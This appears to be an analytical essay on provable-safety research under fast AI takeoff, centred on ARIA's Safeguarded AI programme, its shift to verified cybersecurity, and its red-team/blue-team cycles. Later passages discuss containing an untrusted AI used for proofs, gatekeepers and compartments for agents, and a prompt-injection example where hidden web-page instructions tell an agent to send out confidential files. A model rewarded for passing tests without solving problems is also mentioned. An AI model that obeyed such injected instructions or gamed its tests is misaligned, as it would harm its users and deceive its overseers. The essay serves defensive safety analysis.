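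AI already helps both attackers and defenders of software. People can now prove things about programs, so whether help comes in time depends on how quickly owners replace the vulnerable ones.

Tegmark proposes a more ambitious use of AI, in which the most powerful neural networks turn what they have learned into verified programs, and people deploy those programs instead of the networks. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export this way. If so, an AI close to superintelligence would be extremely good at it. But then the most useful help would come just before time ran out, when an all-or-nothing research program would have the least time to use it.

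A fast takeoff would leave little time. In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence comes a year after an Automated Coder. If the speed-up in safety research began when the Automated Coder arrived, and eight years of work remained, AI would have to make all of that work eight times as fast to finish it before superintelligence. With Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI learns to judge research, the same model allows 1.75 years, so the work would have to go about 4.6 times as fast.

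Provable-safety research has one advantage in such a period, which is that people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust. Researchers could therefore keep using a dangerous system to find proofs after they had stopped trusting its advice. They would need to contain the system while it worked and get specifications and models from somewhere else. A team that had prepared these in advance could use the last months of the window much better than one that had not.

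### People and physical infrastructure

The commenter who predicted a Manhattan Project lasting five to ten years accepted that AI could automate the proofs, but did not accept that people and physical infrastructure would change as fast. Omohundro replied that programmers would only have to ask AI for verified software.

A project by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gives this reply some support. Their system has an AI write a program in Java, a language that many companies already use. The system then translates the program into three kinds of formal model and turns every failed check into instructions for the AI's next attempt. The developer never has to read the formal models. On three control programs for robots, all 15 runs ended with verified code, compared with none of 30 single attempts without this feedback.

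However, Wei and colleagues first had to write between 23 and 81 structured requirements for each robot, which they describe as a non-trivial effort. The programs were also only about 220 to 620 lines long and had to use a restricted form of Java. Somebody in the company will still have to learn how to say precisely what the software should do, even if programmers don't have to learn how to prove things.

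Physical changes are slower. Hickey and his agents took five weeks to design a small test chip from scratch and get it ready for manufacture. The manufacturing run was due to close on 7 September 2026, and the supplier estimated delivery on 12 May 2027, eight months later. Replacing the processors in a country's power stations would also require factories to make them and engineers to install them without interrupting the power supply.

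Omohundro pointed out that technology companies had built new data centres for AI with "unbelievable speed", so physical construction can be fast when companies expect to profit from it. The owner of an old water plant has much less reason to hurry, which may be why Omohundro expected the big changes to come only after a disaster.

In 2024, he and Goldhaber described an optimistic scenario in which people might adapt an open AI model in 2025 to generate verified software, it would spread widely, and the world's software vulnerabilities would then rapidly disappear. They also reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. That expectation was right, but the vulnerabilities have not disappeared. Android's monthly list for November 2026 had more than 200 fixes. The scenario was a possibility, not a forecast, but what happened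 suggests that adoption can lag well behind the ability to produce proofs.

### Work that should wait

If AI is about to make a job much faster, postponing it may be better. In the example where AI triples the pace after two years, a team that starts immediately finishes the ten-year program after four years and eight months. A team that does nothing for the first two years finishes after five years and four months. The first team's two years of early work therefore save eight months. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, they save only about ten weeks.

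Eight months can still decide the outcome, because the team that starts immediately finishes within the five-year window and the team that waits does not. But with a tenfold speed-up, both teams finish in time, and the team that waited could have spent two years on something else.

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro similarly suggested preparing to use future AI tools instead of putting large efforts into building systems with the tools then available. They wrote that a team might spend a year building software to control an industrial process when an AI two years later could produce a verified version in an afternoon.

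Since then, general-purpose AI has overtaken several specialised tools for finding proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that ordinary programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex could replace elaborate proof-finding systems and get better results. Yao designed a method in which one AI directed several others along different branches of a proof. The first version solved 67.8% of the tasks, while a single agent with the same number of calls solved 95.0%. A later version solved some tasks of medium difficulty with fewer resources, but the single agent remained better at the hardest ones. ARIA cancelled a strand of machine-learning research for a similar reason, explaining in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it expected the abilities to arrive "by default".

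Proving things by hand and building tools to find proofs therefore seem like a poor use of time for anyone mainly preparing for later. A proof can still be worth doing early if it protects something in the meantime. For example, a verified login system that keeps out intruders for two years is useful during that time, even if an AI could prove it correct in a day afterwards.

Specifications are likely to keep more of their value, especially where people have to agree on them. Engineers, regulators and the public may need years to decide what an AI-run grid must never do, and a faster prover can't make that decision for them. A written specification also lets researchers use each new AI model as soon as it is available. Its value could fall if AI became very good at drafting specifications, but people would still need time to review the drafts. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026)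 argues that reviewing and testing specifications has become more important now that AI can write the proofs.

Formal descriptions of hardware and programming languages are also worth preparing, since every proof about a program relies on them. As of August 2026, no public general-purpose tool could translate chip designs from Verilog, a standard hardware language, into Lean, so Hickey had to rely on separate automatic checks for the later stages of his design. AI could probably write much of such a tool, but someone would still have to compare its description of the hardware with real chips.

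Tools for auditing specifications may become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. If AI can produce a thousand proofs a day, people will need help finding out which ones prove what was intended. These tools include systems that ask users about ambiguous cases, tests that try altered answers, and simpler restatements of what an AI has proved. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verifying whole collections of programs, warns that even carefully prepared specifications can contain subtle errors. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that researchers still have only limited ways to measure the gap between a specification and what its author intended.

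### Making AI more capable

Work on formal verification can also bring dangerous AI closer, because formal specifications make very good training tasks. Companies improve their models by giving them tasks and rewarding success. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem. This is much harder with a proof checker, which accepts a program only if it is proved correct in every case the specification covers.

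ARIA regards this as an advantage. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said AI companies were eager for new and difficult tasks, and that verifying a firewall or cryptographic protocol could be invaluable to them. ARIA planned to release its tools openly so that the companies could use them. He called this a "win-win", because models trained with the tools would be better at using them.

This kind of training seems to work. Lahiri describes a system that trained on its own filtered specifications and proofs, and then proved Rust programs correct with 3.6 times the accuracy of GPT-4o working without examples. It is less clear how far such gains carry over to other abilities. An AI that gets better at long chains of careful reasoning might also get better at planning or AI research.

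In the worked example, a small change in the window can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the pace still triples after two years, but better training tasks shorten the window from five years to four. Only eight years' worth of work then fits in the window, so the program is unfinished and the expected payoff falls from 70 to 30 on the first odds. If the tasks also made AI quadruple the pace instead of tripling it, the program would finish exactly on time and the payoff would stay at 70.

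A single research programme is unlikely to shorten the time available by close to a year. AI companies already train models on formal mathematics and can have their models write more tasks, so most of the effect on capabilities would happen without ARIA, as would much of the improvement in proofs. Safety researchers' tools affect both capabilities and proofs most when companies would not have built those tools themselves.

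This creates a conflict for the work most worth doing early. A large library of careful specifications and hardware descriptions would be useful to safety researchers for years and would also be excellent material for training AI. Its owners could keep it private, but then fewer outsiders could check it for mistakes. They could instead publish the specifications of systems that most need protection, such as firewalls and power-station controllers, where faster AI progress would at least contribute to proofs that defenders can use.

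## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed its plan

In 2024 ARIA committed £59m to a programme whose main goal was at least ten years away and depended on rival AI developers agreeing to hold back. By mid-2026 it had cancelled the machine-learning part, stopped counting on such an agreement, and offered £20m for verified software that people might use within a couple of years. This is the clearest case so far of a funder having to decide whether provable-safety research should produce useful results before it is finished.

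### The 2024 plan

ARIA calls the plan for a programme its thesis. David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, built his 2024 thesis around three objections that he expected from sceptics, with a technical area to answer each one:

- Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. To answer this, the tooling teams would build a language in which experts on power grids or epidemics could write models and specifications without being mathematicians, along with a checker for proofs.
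- Even with a specification, an AI that provably met it would be too expensive or too weak to compete. The machine-learning team would train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, that had proved limits on its risk and still outperformed uncertified controllers.
- Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them. The applications teams would get an organisation to run one in production.

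Dalrymple wrote that success in any one of the three areas would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a scalable way to make very powerful AI safe.

He hoped these demonstrations would create a scientific consensus that developers could use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Scientists would also need to agree that such systems could protect humanity from rogue AI in less than 15 years, and that developers could meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring them. The leading players could then rationally agree to take the safer route.

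Dalrymple supported this with a simple model of two players who each choose between the safe route and ordinary AI development. The safe route costs them profit for T years, until the most dangerous period is over. If they keep a share α₀ of the profit during those years and all of it afterwards, the share of the total value they keep is

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where γ is the value today of a pound received in a year's time. Dalrymple used an interest rate of 5.33%, so γ is 1/1.0533. He thought people in 2024 expected the safe route to take 30 years and to keep 3% of the profit, which gives an α of 23%. He hoped a successful programme would persuade them that it would take 13 years and keep 6%, which gives 54%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the shorter wait. With 13 years and the original 3%, α would already be 52%.

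In the model, this change of opinion turns a deadlock, where both players prefer to race, into a stag hunt. Each player then does best by making the same choice as the other, whether that is to cooperate or to race. Complete success would therefore have made an agreement possible but not certain. Dalrymple also assumed that a player who took the safe route alone would almost certainly lose the race, so the last step of the plan was all-or-nothing.

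Several other parts could have been useful without any agreement. A grid operator with a formally verified controller would benefit whatever AI companies did. Anyone could use the tools, which Dalrymple wanted to release under open licences, partly so that rival developers could one day check proofs about each other's systems. The machine-learning work would have been the least useful on its own. He expected it to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents, so a single institution would do it in secret, and its demonstration would not directly protect anyone.

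The 13 years in the model would have ended in early 2037, which is probably too late on Kokotajlo's forecast.

### Cancelling the machine-learning work

ARIA had planned to give £18m to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due.

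Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview with ARIA, saying that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the teams, because he now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should just stop immediately, an option Dalrymple said had not occurred to him.

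Dalrymple was right about finding proofs, which AI now does very well. But the cancelled work had other aims too. In the 2024 thesis, he wanted AI that could help experts describe physical systems, for example by extracting measurements from spreadsheets and design drawings, or mathematical models from scientific papers. He also wanted methods for training controllers that came with a more cautious backup for when verification failed. There is much less evidence that general progress in AI will supply these abilities, and the pilot on medicine supply struggled most with describing the real system. ARIA has kept some of this work, since its tooling teams are still developing ways for people and AI to write world models together.

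Dalrymple gave two reasons for applying the tools to software as well as physical systems. The first was that there was less time before AI changed society, so the programme had to make a difference sooner, and people get feedback on software faster. The second was that AI was becoming able to carry out long research projects, and he wanted a toolkit that would help people oversee that work and that AI systems could extend. The first reason is a direct argument for early payoffs, while the second is about preparing for takeoff, when the toolkit's value will depend on people having it ready and using it.

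His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections across the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet, where far more attackers can reach them.

In January 2026 Dalrymple told the Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time. He was still directing a programme meant to provide some of that science, so the remark is good evidence that he had stopped counting on the full programme, though not that a partial version would work.

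ARIA then dropped the second phase of its pilots in physical industries. The pilots were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than letting people put any request to a general-purpose chatbot. But a gatekeeper can't contain an AI that people can also reach without it, and according to ARIA, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available.

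"Falsified" is a little strong, because a company that has released one dangerous model can still withhold the next. But the original plan needed all the leading developers to withhold dangerous models, and that had become much less likely.

### The second thesis

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he became an adviser. In May, Ammann published a second thesis that moved the £18m from machine learning into tooling. It also changed the programme's aim from the early consensus on gatekeepers to societal resilience, which means making software, hardware and infrastructure better able to withstand attacks and failures. Dalrymple had already listed resilience against rogue AI among the benefits in 2024, but he expected it to come with the consensus.

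Ammann describes three routes to impact, which correspond closely to protection, inputs and evidence:

- Direct impact comes from verified components and systems that people use, starting with cybersecurity.
- Ecosystem impact comes from researchers and companies building on the programme's open-source tools after it ends.
- Discursive impact comes from working examples that change what engineers, regulators and safety researchers believe is possible, and so what they attempt.

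The programme ends in December 2027, and only its direct impact is likely to be large by then. Ammann writes that discursive impact builds slowly and that, if the programme succeeds, other people will build its most consequential applications afterwards. The revised plan therefore still relies mainly on benefits that take a fairly long time to appear.

Some of the programme's tools could take years to become useful. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eleven theory projects that were still active in September 2026. Together, they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Other teams are designing a database that lets many AI agents work on a proof in parallel and stores a statement as a theorem only if it comes with a proof. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model,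 the basis of the database language SQL. The first commercial SQL database went on sale nine years later, in 1979. AI might make adoption faster this time, especially if AI agents are the main users, but a team that wanted results by 2028 would not choose this project for its direct benefits.

### Eight weeks at a time

The direct benefits are supposed to come mostly from a £20m competition in cybersecurity, which is about a third of the programme's total budget. In Ammann's call for proposals, from May 2026, ARIA offers to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, and one independent "red team" to attack it. Each blue team gets roughly £2.5m to £3.5m. ARIA expects most of them to have only two to four people, who might spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. The cycles last eight weeks:

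1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a specification, under stated assumptions about attackers. The red team can watch and prepare.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component. It then reports what it tried and gives instructions for reproducing any successful attack.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

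ARIA planned to start on 1 September 2026 and finish at the end of November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles. It chose short cycles because nobody knows how large a system AI will be able to verify a year from now. Short cycles let teams choose harder targets as AI improves, instead of committing at the start to one that might prove impossible or trivial, and they are also a sensible way to work when the deadline is unknown.

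Ammann says the best targets will often form a "tractability ladder", in which the early targets are useful by themselves and working on them prepares a team for harder ones. One of her examples is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to and control remote computers. Almost all servers rely on it. In 2024 researchers announced regreSSHion, a flaw in a widely used SSH server that could let an attacker take complete control of a machine without a password.

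A blue team would start by verifying the code that reads incoming data, sets up the encrypted connection and checks the user's login. It could then verify the code that lets one connection carry several streams of data. The last step is a complete SSH server that administrators could install in place of their current one.

The attacker in this example has no valid login but can send any data to the server at any time. The proof for the lowest rung would have to show four things:

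- The server either handles the data as the SSH standard requires or rejects it.
- Malformed data can't make the server misuse its memory.
- The server moves from one stage of connecting and logging in to the next only when the standard allows it.
- Nobody gets a session without completing a valid login as an authorised user.

These statements must hold even when several events happen at once or one interrupts another, which is how regreSSHion worked. The proof would assume that the encryption functions and the operating system's kernel are correct.

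This is a good first target because it covers the code that an attacker without a login can reach directly. A team that finished it could close one path into a server almost completely, although an attacker with a stolen password could still get in. If the team verified only the code that reads data, a flaw in the login code might still let anyone in. Some of each rung's benefit therefore comes only when it is finished, but a small team has a realistic chance of finishing one within a few months.

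The lower rungs may still be less useful alone than they appear. Nobody can log in through a verified boundary until someone connects it to the rest of a working server, and Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in verified systems in that kind of connecting code. Administrators might also prefer to wait for the complete server instead of installing a lower rung, which would then protect nobody.

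ARIA has tried to deal with this by making adoption part of the competition. It prefers components that operators can add to old infrastructure without redesigning it, and it rejects proposals with no plausible route to deployment. If a team takes no steps towards deploying or selling its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly. For a team that finishes in November 2027, the 12 months would end in late 2028. On the shortest forecasts, the development window might be nearly over by then.

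### The first cycles

ARIA planned to tell the first applicants its decision by 31 July 2026. The notice *ARIA*, from the British innovation network Innovate UK Business Connect, describes another round for blue teams, which opened on 4 September and closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. By that round, ARIA was reviewing applications every three months, rather than about once a month as it had expected in May.

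As of 3 December 2026, ARIA had not named the successful teams and said it would announce them "in the coming months". It does not appear to have published any results from the cycles. On the original schedule, the first cycle would have ended in late October. A team that starts in early January 2027 will have time for five full cycles, and so fewer chances to move up its ladder.

If ARIA's red team fails to break in, that will be weaker evidence of security than a similar failure was in DARPA's HACMS program. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each round of attacks. ARIA's will have one week to attack three to five systems, although it can prepare beforehand and will use AI. Ammann requires the blue teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, which will let other people keep looking for gaps.

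Successful attacks could be more informative. If most exploit missing requirements or unverified code, the proofs will have worked as intended and the teams will know where to improve. In 2024, Dalrymple criticised red-teaming as a basis for releasing AI, because people can't try everything. The new programme's red team looks for what the proofs left out, which is a more suitable use of red-teaming.

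Even a good result would not show how much the proofs had contributed. Another suggested target is a verified server for TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. Ammann mentions an alternative, Rustls, which is memory-safe but not formally verified. If the red team attacked both and could break neither, the proofs might have added little, at least against the attacks it tried. ARIA would have much better evidence that further verification was worth the money if the team could break only Rustls.

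For now, the change of plan is evidence about ARIA's beliefs. Its directors came to think that they had less time and that verified software was a better use of it, but they could be wrong about either. Their choice also doesn't independently confirm the earlier successes with verified software, because Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple cited that program in support of the new direction. Her experience may well have made the decision better informed, but HACMS should not count twice, once for its results and again because ARIA followed its example.

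### Postponed or given up

In the November 2025 interview, ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials once they are mature enough. But she leaves open whether to hold another competition for applications in 2027, the year the programme will end.

Two of the example targets in Ammann's call for proposals would be useful parts of a gatekeeper. One is a verified path for everything an AI produces, including text, commands to machines and requests to use other software. The proof would show that every output has to pass through a fixed series of checks, but not that the checks are any good.

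The other is a system for running AI agents in separate compartments. An agent could use a file, a tool or a network address only if it held an unforgeable token for it, and could pass on only the authority it already had. The design assumes that an attacker may have taken over the agent. If someone hid instructions in a web page telling the agent to send out confidential files, the agent might obey, but it could not open any file or contact any address without the right token. It could still do harm with the tokens it held, for example by sending a false message to someone it was allowed to contact.

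Neither target needs a model of people, power grids or viruses, so a team could attempt either one now. Both would be useful to a company that runs AI agents, even if no one builds the rest of a gatekeeper. The original gatekeeper would also have judged the consequences of each action in the world. ARIA has no competition open for that part and has postponed it, probably until after the programme ends.

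ARIA has given up the agreement as a goal of this programme, even if its directors would still welcome it. The programme no longer depends on a consensus, and none of its competitions is meant to produce one. Ammann did not rule out a consensus, however, and impressive demonstrations might still make governments more interested in one.

If the development window stays open into the late 2030s, other people could use ARIA's languages and tools to finish a gatekeeper and try again for an agreement to use it. If the window closes around 2030, postponing the gatekeeper will have had about the same effect as abandoning it, and the programme's contribution would depend largely on which verified components people had installed by then.
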